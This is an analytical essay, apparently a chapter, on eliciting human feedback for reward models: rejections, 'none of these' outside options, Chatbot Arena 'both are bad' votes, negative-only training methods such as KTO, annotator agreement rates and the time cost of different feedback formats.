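A ranking shows which draft came last, but the last draft may still be good. Tom ranks draft A first, as Maya does, although he thinks all three replies to the worried patient are unfit to send. Someone who objects to draft C might mean that it is worse than A and B (relative dis-preference) or that nobody should send it whatever the alternatives (absolute dis-preference). Choices among the drafts can show relative dis-preference, but showing absolute dis-preference requires comparing the drafts with something else.

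### Rejecting one draft out of three

Suppose an interface asks which draft to throw out, so the possible answers are "not A", "not B" and "not C". A modeller can treat "not C" like an instruction and ground it in a coin toss between A and B. A perfectly rational person then says "not C" only if

(r(A) + r(B))/2 ≥ (r(B) + r(C))/2 and (r(A) + r(B))/2 ≥ (r(A) + r(C))/2.

B's reward cancels from the first inequality, which leaves r(A) ≥ r(C). A's reward cancels from the second, which leaves r(B) ≥ r(C). So C is no better than either A or B, but the answer doesn't determine which of A and B is better.

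For a person who makes mistakes, the average of the two remaining drafts is half the total reward of all three, minus half the reward of the rejected one. The total is the same for every answer and cancels, so

P("not C") = exp(−β · r(C)/2) / Σ exp(−β · r(c)/2).

This is a Boltzmann choice of the worst draft, with β halved. If drafts A, B and C have rewards of 2, 2 and 0 and β is 1, the person rejects C with probability 0.58. With the full β, as in choosing the best draft, the probability would be 0.79.

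The discrepancy grows with the number of drafts, because each "not" answer then covers a mixture of more drafts and removing one changes the average less. With nine drafts worth 2 and one worth 0, the encoding predicts that a person will reject the bad draft only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the more careful chooser. The formalism allows a modeller to correct this by giving rejections a larger β.

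How a system interprets "not C" also depends on which other answers it assumes the person could have given. "Not C" and "A and B are equally good" are both modelled as a coin toss between A and B. A system that assumed the person could also have picked a single favourite would therefore treat a complaint about C as a tie between A and B.

None of this helps Tom, because a constant added to all the rewards still cancels out. A system therefore can't distinguish the worst of three good drafts from the worst of three bad ones.

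### Punishment and what the person expected

Some systems let people press a button to reward or punish a single behaviour, which looks like an absolute judgement. Jeon and colleagues turn it into a choice between two trajectories. Rewarding the robot stands for what it did, and punishing it stands for what the person expected it to do. They cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how it did relative to their expectations. The probability of punishment is

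P(punish) = σ(β · (r(expected) − r(actual))).

This supplies the comparison that Tom's clicks lacked, but it changes what "bad" means.

| Value of the draft sent | Value of the draft expected | P(punish), with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
| −3 | −5 | 0.12 |

The button gives the same result for a bad draft and for a decent one that disappointed a demanding reader. In the last row, a bad draft usually earns a reward because the reader expected worse.

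Jeon and colleagues note that the learner doesn't necessarily observe the trajectory the person expected. Suppose the learner thinks a draft is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, and the person punishes the learner for it. If the learner knows the person expected something worth 0, the probability that the draft is worth −2 rises to 0.88. If it knows the person expected something worth 4, the probability rises only to 0.53, because a draft of either value would have disappointed them.

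A steady expectation would be enough for many purposes. If someone judges many drafts against the same unseen standard, how often each draft is punished shows how far it lies above or below that standard, so the system can compare drafts that the person never saw together. These comparisons become unreliable if the standard moves. For example, if expectations rise as fast as the drafts improve, the rate of punishment never falls.

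### Adding "none of these"

Economists who study consumer choice include an outside option in the choice set, meaning the possibility of buying nothing. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this to reward models by letting annotators reject every response they see. The derivation takes two lines. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1,

P(A) / P(none) = exp(r(A)) / exp(r(none)).

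Setting r(none) to 0 and taking logs gives

r(A) = log P(A) − log P(none).

A reward is now positive if people are more likely to choose the response than to reject everything, and negative if they are less likely to. Adding a constant to the drafts' rewards, but not to the reward for rejecting everything, changes the probabilities, so the data determine the constant. For Maya and Tom, whose clicks on the three drafts were indistinguishable, the model predicts the following.

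| Person | Rewards of A, B and C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tom | −3, −5, −5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

A single answer of "none" is nearly ten times as probable from Tom as from Maya.

The choice model can treat "none of these" as one more member of the choice set, which its defenders can fairly claim as a success. The option can also stand for an ordinary behaviour, such as leaving the reply to a doctor. But rejecting a draft then shows only that it is worse than that alternative. If Tom learns that no doctor can write until Monday, he may decide that draft A is acceptable.

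Rho and Lee treat the outside option as a threshold that varies with the prompt, not as a particular behaviour, on the grounds that people are stricter about factual questions than about creative ones. Their reward therefore indicates whether a response is good enough for its prompt. It doesn't put different prompts on a common scale, so it can't be used to decide whether a small improvement on one is worth a large loss on another.

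Zero is also a lenient standard. An annotator offered only a response with a reward of 0 would reject it half the time. A clinic that wanted people to accept 95 per cent of its replies would need replies with a reward of at least log 19, about 2.9.

### What can move the zero

Near-copies distort the outside option as they distort other choices. Suppose people reject a draft half the time, which gives it a reward of 0. If they see two copies of it and still reject everything half the time, they choose each copy a quarter of the time, and its learned reward is log(0.25/0.50) = −0.69. The draft now counts as unacceptable, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. Rho and Lee consider Luce's assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting and say that tasks with correlated options would need a richer model.

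People may also say "none" because they can't decide. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020), a paper in economic theory, lets the value of deferring a choice depend on which options are on the list. In its model, the relative popularity of the options stays the same from list to list, but the chance that a person picks any option at all changes. Priya, who can't weigh accuracy against kindness, might reject drafts A and B when she sees them together but accept either one on its own. A system with a fixed zero would rate both drafts as poor because she rejected them.

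Developers can shift the zero when they clean their data. Rho and Lee warn against discarding some "none" answers to balance a dataset. If 40 per cent of answers were "none" and a developer discarded enough to cut the share to 20 per cent, every response would appear better by log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4), or 0.98. According to Rho and Lee, the developers of HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, let annotators answer that neither response was valid but removed all those cases before training.

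Language models that stand in for annotators may make a similar error. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models difficult selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose that option when a solution existed. When none existed, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59 per cent, an open model with 120 billion parameters 56 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 3 per cent. These problems had definite answers, so the models might behave differently when judging drafts. If they showed the same bias, their labels would make bad drafts look acceptable.

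### Picking the best of many bad answers

The zero is useful in best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and sends the one that its reward model scores highest. An ordinary reward model's scores don't show whether that response is any good. Even a model with a meaningful zero makes mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with N. If every response to a difficult prompt is bad, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of scoring above zero by error, the chance that at least one of 32 responses does so is 81 per cent.

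Rho and Lee raise the bar as N grows. If F(τ) is the share of responses to difficult prompts that score below τ, their threshold satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0),

which keeps the chance of a false acceptance at its level for one response. In the example, each of the 32 responses could then have only a 0.16 per cent chance of passing. Their system generates responses in batches, stops once one passes the threshold, and can decline to answer if none does.

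They tested this on a model with 270 million parameters that continued film reviews. A program that scores how positive a text is served as the annotator, with random errors added, and any continuation it scored as negative counted as unacceptable.

| Method | Unacceptable responses approved | Share of approved responses that were good | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 88.0% | 0.486 |
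| Two batches of 16, with raised thresholds | 63 | 94.3% | 0.466 |

With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the number of bad approvals rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though the average score improved. The raised thresholds cut that number by 70 per cent. The table also implies that the cautious system approved about a third fewer good responses, a loss that isn't visible in the average score. The counts don't quite fit the description of the experiment. If the 210 bad approvals are 12 per cent of all approvals, there were about 1,750 approvals, but Rho and Lee say they used 1,000 prompts.

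Both systems in the table used a reward model trained with the outside option, so the comparison measures the benefit of a higher threshold. A developer can set that threshold sensibly only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero. The comparison doesn't show how consistently human annotators would use "none of these".

### "Both are bad" votes

Chatbot Arena added a "both are bad" button in April 2023 and has since collected these votes from the public. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts about 1.8 million votes up to August 2024, of which 17.0 per cent, or roughly 305,000, rejected both answers.

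Model ratings usually don't reflect that rejection. Code quoted in *Human level representation?*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, gives each model half a win for a "both are bad" vote, the same as for a tie. So when a strong and a weak model both fail, their ratings move closer together. A commenter in the thread suggested counting the vote as a win for human intelligence over both models, which would amount to adding an outside option to the leaderboard.

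To use the votes that way, a developer would need the public's standard to stay fixed, and it apparently doesn't. In the study's 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes within the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent on average.

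If the two answers in a pair are equally good and everyone follows the outside-option model, those percentages correspond to rewards of 1.00 and 0.50. A reward model trained on the votes would show the answers' reward falling by half, although the same models were writing them.

Over the part of 2024 that the data cover, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Relative judgements stayed much steadier, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes.

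Harder questions could explain some of the rise, but the increase was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts and 1.57 after adjusting for the recorded features of the prompt and conversation. The public data contain no prompt text, so the adjustment can't be complete. Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and those who joined later were harsher from their first vote. This pattern fits Jeon and colleagues' account of punishment, in which people judge an answer against what they have come to expect from chatbots in general. But the models on the site improved almost steadily over the same months, so the study can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that changed in that time. It also can't show whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

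A developer can correct for much of this drift by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. Eighteen unchanged models had enough votes for a test, and their "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs reduced that rise to 0.19 points.

More recent votes show that models have improved. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), the write-up of a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, reports on contests between the 25 best models of each period. Users rejected both answers 17 to 20 per cent of the time before reasoning models appeared, about 12 per cent after OpenAI released o1, and about 9 per cent in the latest period. For software questions from experts, the rate fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If users' standards kept rising over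 that time, these figures understate the improvement. Ratings based only on which answer won could not have shown this improvement, because they can rise indefinitely while users remain dissatisfied.

### Where the lost probability goes

A developer who knows that an answer is bad may want to train a language model directly against it. The obvious method is to lower the answer's probability. But the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so some others must rise, and labeling the answer as bad doesn't determine which ones.

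Suppose a model produces a good draft A with probability 0.10, a bad draft B with probability 0.60 and another bad draft C with probability 0.30. It computes these probabilities from scores using the Boltzmann formula. An annotator has seen only C and rejected it. A training step that lowers log P(C) reduces C's score in proportion to 1 − P(C) and raises every other score in proportion to that option's current probability. The bad draft B's score therefore rises most, because B is more likely than A.

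| Draft | At the start | After one step against C | With a penalty for drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| B (bad, never labelled) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| C (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.125 |

The step size is 1, and the last column is explained below. Rejecting a bad draft has made the good one less likely. Further steps would make this worse, and there is no natural place to stop because log P(C) has no lower bound. In a real language model, different answers also share parameters, so the damage can spread to unrelated text. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, call the result "catastrophic unlearning" and say it makes the model useless.

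Adding an explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model is one way to limit this. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who study learning from negative feedback alone, use a penalty of this kind. If P₀ is the starting model, training minimises

log P(C) + λ · Σ P₀(y) · log(P₀(y) / P(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers. For λ large enough, the solution is

P(C) = (λ · P₀(C) − 1) / (λ − 1), and P(y) = λ · P₀(y) / (λ − 1) for every other answer.

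The last column of the table uses λ = 5. A and B both grow by a quarter, so the good draft gains in proportion to its starting probability, and training has a definite end point. But the penalty must be strong enough. If λ is below 1/P₀(C), which is 3.3 here, the formula gives a negative P(C), which means no minimum exists and training keeps pushing C towards zero. The same condition applies to a collection of bad answers sampled from the starting model, with their combined probability in place of P₀(C). B still rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because the penalty preserves the starting ratio of A to B.

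### Single labels in place of pairs

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains on separate answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let m(y) = log(P(y)/P₀(y)), which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss is

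- w₁ · (1 − σ(β · (m(y) − z))) for a desirable answer, and
- w₂ · (1 − σ(β · (z − m(y)))) for an undesirable one.

The weights w₁ and w₂ let a developer compensate for having more labels of one kind. The reference point z is the average of m over the model's own answers. This average is also a standard measure of how far the model has drifted. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the method to image generation, describes z as an average over all prompts.

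The σ function weakens the push against a bad answer as that answer becomes less likely. With β at 1 and z at 0, the push has 1 per cent of its original strength once the answer is 400 times less likely than at the start. This stops the answer's probability from falling endlessly, as it does under the simple method. The σ function doesn't determine which answers gain the lost probability, so KTO relies on desirable examples for that.

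Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer desirable examples. In another of their experiments, a simplified form of reinforcement learning with cruder labels, +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one, performed as well as DPO on all but the largest of seven models.

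This is good evidence that training doesn't need pairs, with two qualifications. In the KTO experiments, none of these training methods improved much on ordinary fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a draw with DPO at that scale is weak evidence. The labels for the main comparison also came from splitting preference pairs, so an "undesirable" answer was one that had lost to another, and some of those answers may have been good. The comparison therefore tests whether KTO can work with weaker information, not how much it would gain from people's actual judgements that an answer is bad. Researchers have continued to build on KTO. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

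### Learning only from rejections

Duan and colleagues start from a problem that Tom would recognise. In safety datasets, the preferred answer is often only the less harmful of two, and some preferred answers are toxic. DPO makes such answers more likely. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation, discards the preferred answers and compares each rejected one with a group of answers that the model generates itself. The loss is

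−log σ( β · average of log(P(yᵢ)/P₋(yᵢ)) − α · log(P(rejected)/P₊(rejected)) ),

where the average runs over K of the model's own answers, and α and β are weights. P₋ is a more harmful reference model, such as the original, and P₊ is a more helpful one, such as the version from the previous round of training.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the model's typical output as the winner. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the model's own answers correspond to the behaviour the person expected, with the advantage that the learner can observe them. Probability taken from the losing answer can also move to these answers. Averaging over several of them limits the harm if one is bad.

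The method works only if the model's own answers are better on the whole than the rejected ones. In the three-draft example, the model's answers would mostly be copies of B, so training would reinforce a bad draft. Duan and colleagues reduce this risk by including moral instructions in some of the prompts that generate the answers. The rejections are the only human labels, but these instructions also provide guidance about what a good answer looks like.

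They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety judgements. They report that the method produced less harmful and more informative answers than strong alternatives, including DPO and a method that simply lowers the probability of rejected answers, with comparable quality and more stable training. Fine-tuning on only the preferred answers reduced Alpaca's harmfulness score from 1.36 to −0.35, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 38.6 to 33.2.

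No choice of loss can deal with Tom's complaint if A, B and C are the only drafts the model ever produces. Their probabilities must add up to one, so training can't make all three less likely. Labelling them all as bad helps only if the model can do something else, such as asking the patient a question or passing the message to a doctor. Otherwise, a separate program has to withhold the best draft if it falls below a threshold.

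## What people can reliably report, and at what cost

A ranking of four drafts gives more information than a single pick only if people have an order in mind and report it carefully. A tie button helps only if people press it when two drafts seem equal. Economists have studied similar answers from people who stood to receive what they chose, and AI developers have measured how often annotators agree. But the broadest comparison of feedback types relies on simulated people.

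### Naming more than one option

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 lists of two, three or four options and let them name as many as they liked from each. Every option was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops and restaurants. Each person's reward came from one list drawn at random. People who had named some but not all of its options then made a final choice from it, and lost some cash if they chose something they hadn't named. People who had named all of its options received one of them at random.

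People named both options in 16 per cent of pairs, and more than one option in 54 per cent of lists of three and 71 per cent of lists of four. Longer lists leave more room for ties, but the payment rule probably explains some of the increase. Someone who liked the bookshop cards best and the coffee cards second could name both from a list of three and still take the bookshop cards at the end. Also naming a worse option was risky only if it meant naming every option on the list, as it always did in a pair. The figure for pairs is therefore the best measure of ties, though it may include people who couldn't decide and were happy to leave it to chance.

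Ties were also widespread. For 100 of the 138 people, a consistent order that allowed ties explained at least 35 of their 50 answers, and 83 per cent of those orders contained at least one tie.

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) used a stricter rule, under which a computer always picked at random from the options a person had named. The 214 participants chose among four small paid jobs: adding numbers, correcting spelling, memorising letters and copying them. Each participant then did one job for three minutes and kept the earnings. Across the experiment, participants named more than one job in 54 per cent of their answers. When they were free to name several jobs and earned nothing extra for doing so, only 15 per cent of people always named just one.

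The same people also answered with a bonus, worth one cent if they named every job on the list and proportionally less if they named fewer. With the bonus, 42 per cent of people at least once left out a job they had named without it, although someone who names a job for nothing should still name it for a fraction of a cent. Among those whose answers fitted a consistent order, the average number of tied pairs, out of six, was 1.65 without the bonus and 2.89 with it. If a one-cent bonus can change answers that much, an extra click on an annotation website might too.

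The best evidence that the ties were real comes from the 33 people who named exactly the same jobs with and without the bonus. All but one of them had a consistent order, with an average of 2.1 tied pairs. These were the most reliable fifth of the group, so they may not be typical.

Another 51 people had to name exactly one job from each list. Someone who breaks a tie for best between two jobs at random has a one in eight chance of favouring the same job in all four lists that contain both. Yet 57 per cent of these people never contradicted themselves, compared with 44 per cent of those who could name several jobs. That difference could be chance, and consistency is harder when there are more possible answers. But the 57 per cent suggests that many people broke ties by habit. The habit wasn't choosing by screen position, because the computer shuffled the jobs. Habitual tie-breaking would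 weaken the defenders' claim that repeated clicks will eventually reveal a tie, which assumes that people break ties at random. The evidence is indirect, because most of the people who had to name one job never had the chance to report ties.

### Being allowed not to choose

Omar would name both drafts, but Priya might prefer not to answer. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose better when they can defer. Participants saw lists of two to five headsets with similar prices and different strengths. One group had to choose from every list, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now" and decide later. One person in four won a headset. Winners who had deferred on the list that determined their prize paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second, and changing an earlier choice cost more.

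Of the 154 people who could defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half the lists. The table shows, for both experiments combined, the share of each group whose actual choices never contradicted each other.

| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Everyone, minus the share expected from random choices | 57% | 61% |
| People who scored low on indecisiveness | 70% | 72% |
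| People who scored high on indecisiveness | 47% | 78% |

The first row supports the critics, who say that forcing a choice between incomparable options produces noise. But people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap from 14 points to 4. The last row is stronger evidence because the gap appears among people who described themselves as indecisive on a questionnaire, as the critics would expect, but those figures are not adjusted. In a separate experiment with money lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference between people who had to choose and people who didn't.

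The first experiment also included lists with only one headset. Deferring on these lists was pointless, since the person would have to take that headset later anyway and might pay £1 for the delay, but 58 people did it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because their other deferrals were hard to interpret. The *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (2022) includes them, along with a few people who seemed to choose at random, and the gap between the groups (56 versus 72 per cent) barely changes.

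Those 58 people deferred when only one headset was on the list, so incomparability can't have been their reason. A developer who added a "skip" button to an annotation form and treated every skip as a sign of incomparability would misread people like them. The form would need to ask why the person skipped, or offer separate answers for "equally good", "can't compare" and "none of these".

### How often annotators agree

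Headset buyers report only their own preferences, whereas annotators usually follow instructions about what makes a response good. If two annotators with the same instructions disagree, at least one has made a mistake or the instructions leave part of the judgment to personal taste.

The early figures for agreement look poor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four short texts. Its authors agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on the most positive continuation of a story and 46 per cent on the best summary. They explain that the four texts often came from the same model and were very similar.

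A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time and with labellers 77 per cent. These comparisons had two options, so random answers would agree half the time instead of a quarter. To put the figures on one scale, we can calculate

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. The table takes chance to be 25 per cent for four options and 50 per cent for two.

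| Year | Who agreed | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers with each other, four options | 60% | 0.47 |
| 2019 | Researchers with labellers, story continuations | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019 | Researchers with labellers, summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2020 | Researchers with each other, summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020 | Researchers with labellers, summaries | 77% | 0.54 |
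| 2022 | InstructGPT's labellers with each other | 73% | 0.45 |
| 2022 | Labellers who supplied no InstructGPT training data | 77% | 0.55 |
| 2024 | People recruited online | about 58% | 0.17 |

After correcting for chance, researchers agreed with each other equally well in 2019 and 2020, but the labellers improved. By 2020 the developers were training the labellers, comparing their answers with the researchers' own, answering their questions in a chat room and dismissing the least accurate. The InstructGPT figures, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also come from carefully selected labellers.

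The most recent figure in the table is among the lowest. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) asked people on the recruitment site Prolific which of two texts was better for a stated outcome. It reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and the table gives the equivalent raw percentage, assuming people chose both answers equally often. GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.22 against 0.17), and the paper concludes that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human annotators. But with agreement this low, matching human annotators is an easy test to pass. The table therefore doesn't show annotators getting better over time, and agreement depends at least as much on the question and who answers it as on the year.

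If two people have the same rewards and make independent mistakes, 73 per cent agreement means each picks the better response about 84 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.65. But people who never make mistakes and have different tastes could also agree 73 per cent of the time.

The summarisation study gives some evidence about which is more likely. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. That suggests many disagreements arose because one person had missed something, though discussion also puts pressure on people to conform. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. It would have risen to 81 if the labellers had erred independently and all pairs had been equally hard, so the labellers probably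 shared some errors, or some pairs were hard for everybody. In either case, extra votes help less than they would under those assumptions. The developers usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

Labellers in that study also reported their confidence on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence answers were less useful for training, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. This is modest evidence from human labellers that the stated strength of a preference is informative and that weak preferences are still worth recording.

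We can learn little about ties from any of this. The 2020 agreement figures exclude every comparison in which either person was indifferent, which removes some of the hardest cases. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, did the same in its study of summaries, but people there marked only about 1 per cent of judgements as ties. Visitors to Chatbot Arena declare draws in 30 to 40 per cent of votes. The texts and the people differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a developer can't assume that a low tie rate means few responses are equally good.

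The agreement figures also don't show how well labellers agree on the lower places in a ranking. The 2019 labellers named only a favourite. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses, but the single figure of 73 per cent doesn't separate agreement at the top of the list from agreement at the bottom.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

Collecting scores as well as comparisons can give a developer more information from each annotator, because scores can show how strong a preference is, but this works only if both express the same underlying reward. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bansal and colleagues that found significant disagreement between the preferences implied by ratings and by rankings, for both human and AI annotators. For example, a pool of annotators may give response A the higher score but choose B when they see the two side by side.

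Some disagreement between ratings and comparisons is inevitable. If each puts a pair in the right order 84 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree on 27 per cent of pairs even though both measure the same thing. Some pairs also receive equal ratings, whereas a forced comparison always produces a winner.

Asking the same people the same question twice would help separate error from a real difference between comparisons and ratings. Suppose repeated comparisons matched 90 per cent of the time, and so did the orders implied by repeated ratings. If people judged by the same reward in both formats, with independent errors, their comparisons would also match the orders implied by their ratings about 90 per cent of the time. If they matched only 73 per cent of the time, people would be judging different things in the two formats. They might notice an error in a response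 more readily when a correct response is beside it, or judge a response on its own mainly by how thorough it looks.

In that case, multiplying the probabilities of ratings and comparisons, as in the reward-rational model, would blend two different reward functions. It would also be hard to tell which format was better, because a system would tend to do well on tests that used the format it was trained on, whether ratings or side-by-side comparisons. To show that richer feedback improves a model, researchers therefore need a test that uses neither format, such as whether users completed their task.

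Older evidence also counts against scores. The 2019 study first asked people for absolute numbers, but they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In its synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. This was an informal observation in a footnote, but it points to the central difficulty with cardinal feedback. A number can be more informative than a comparison in principle, but less reliable in practice.

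### Comparing kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues, whose encoding of ratings failed earlier, ran a much broader comparison. They used a program to simulate six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. A description assigns a value to a group of similar situations. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, using 10,000 pieces of feedback, and tested the models in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

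With error-free feedback, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in the various environments, and descriptions usually did best. But the program produced each description by averaging the true reward over a group of similar moments. That takes far more effort than a click, and a person could hardly do it 10,000 times, so giving the same number of answers of each kind would not take equal effort. The demonstrations came from expert systems, so they too were better than many people could manage.

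Metz and colleagues then added errors of comparable size to every kind of feedback. In the two running and walking tasks for which they report detailed figures, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy. The experiment measured how well each kind of feedback tolerates a given amount of error, but not how much error people would make with each kind, which a developer choosing between them needs to know. The program also skipped comparisons between trajectories with nearly equal rewards, so the experiment didn't test how people would handle them.

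Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for one simulated running robot, but for a walking robot it was no better than the average single kind. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't reliably fix this. Metz and colleagues also found that a robot could perform poorly even when its learned reward correlated well with the true one, or perform well when the correlation was weak. Researchers who report only the reward model's accuracy may therefore pick the wrong kind of feedback.

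The best kind of feedback depends on how reliable the person is, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a system is unsure whether someone wants a robot to keep left or right, and whether they want it to go fast or slow. Four routes cover the possible combinations. A route is worth 2 if it matches both wishes, 0 if it matches one and −2 if it matches neither. Another 12 routes, down the middle at medium speed, are worth 0. The person can either demonstrate a route, which the system models as a Boltzmann choice from all 16, or compare the fast left route with the fast right one.

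| Reliability of the person (β) | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 0.42 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 1.44 bits | 0.87 bits |

One demonstration from a reliable person answers both questions, whereas the comparison can show only whether they prefer left or right. An unreliable person demonstrates an ordinary route 70 per cent of the time, which reveals nothing. The table's figures are for people who are equally reliable at both tasks. If someone compares routes with β at 2 but demonstrates them with β at 1, perhaps because the controls are awkward, a comparison is worth twice as much as a demonstration.

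### What an answer costs

Gerasimou also recorded how long people took. The table gives the average time in seconds.

| Options on the list | Named one | Named two | Named three | Named four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | 7.6 | – | – |
| 3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | – |
| 4 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 13.1 |

Letting people report ties appears to add little time. Naming both options in a pair took 30 per cent longer than naming one, but people did so in only 16 per cent of pairs, so ties added about 5 per cent to the total time spent on pairs. The true increase may be smaller, because the tied pairs may have been the hard ones, where a forced choice would have been slow too. Gerasimou notes that ticking a second box could also account for some of the difference.

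To assess rankings, we can combine these times with the earlier estimates of how much information an answer gives when the options are nearly equal. A pick from four options gives as much information as 1.5 ordinary comparisons, and a full ranking of four gives as much as 3.8. Gerasimou didn't ask for rankings, so we assume that ranking four options takes as long as three fresh picks, from lists of four, three and two, or 21.4 seconds in total.

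Gift cards take almost no time to read, and participants saw the same six options repeatedly. Suppose instead that an annotator is comparing long drafts, and needs a minute to read each one and six seconds to make each pick.

| Answer | Gift cards: value of an hour's work | Long drafts: value of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two | 620 comparisons | 29 comparisons |
| Best of four | 650 comparisons | 22 comparisons |
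| Full ranking of four | 640 comparisons | 53 comparisons |

The question format hardly matters for gift cards. For long drafts, asking only for the best of four is the worst use of annotators' time, because they read four drafts and report very little about three of them. An hour spent ranking drafts is nearly twice as useful as an hour spent comparing pairs, since the additional picks require no more reading.

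That advantage depends on how carefully people fill in the lower places. If an annotator's β is half as large for the second and third picks as for the first, those picks give a quarter of the information they otherwise would. The ranking then gives as much information as 2.1 comparisons instead of 3.8, and an hour of ranking long drafts is equivalent to 29 comparisons, the same as an hour of comparing pairs.
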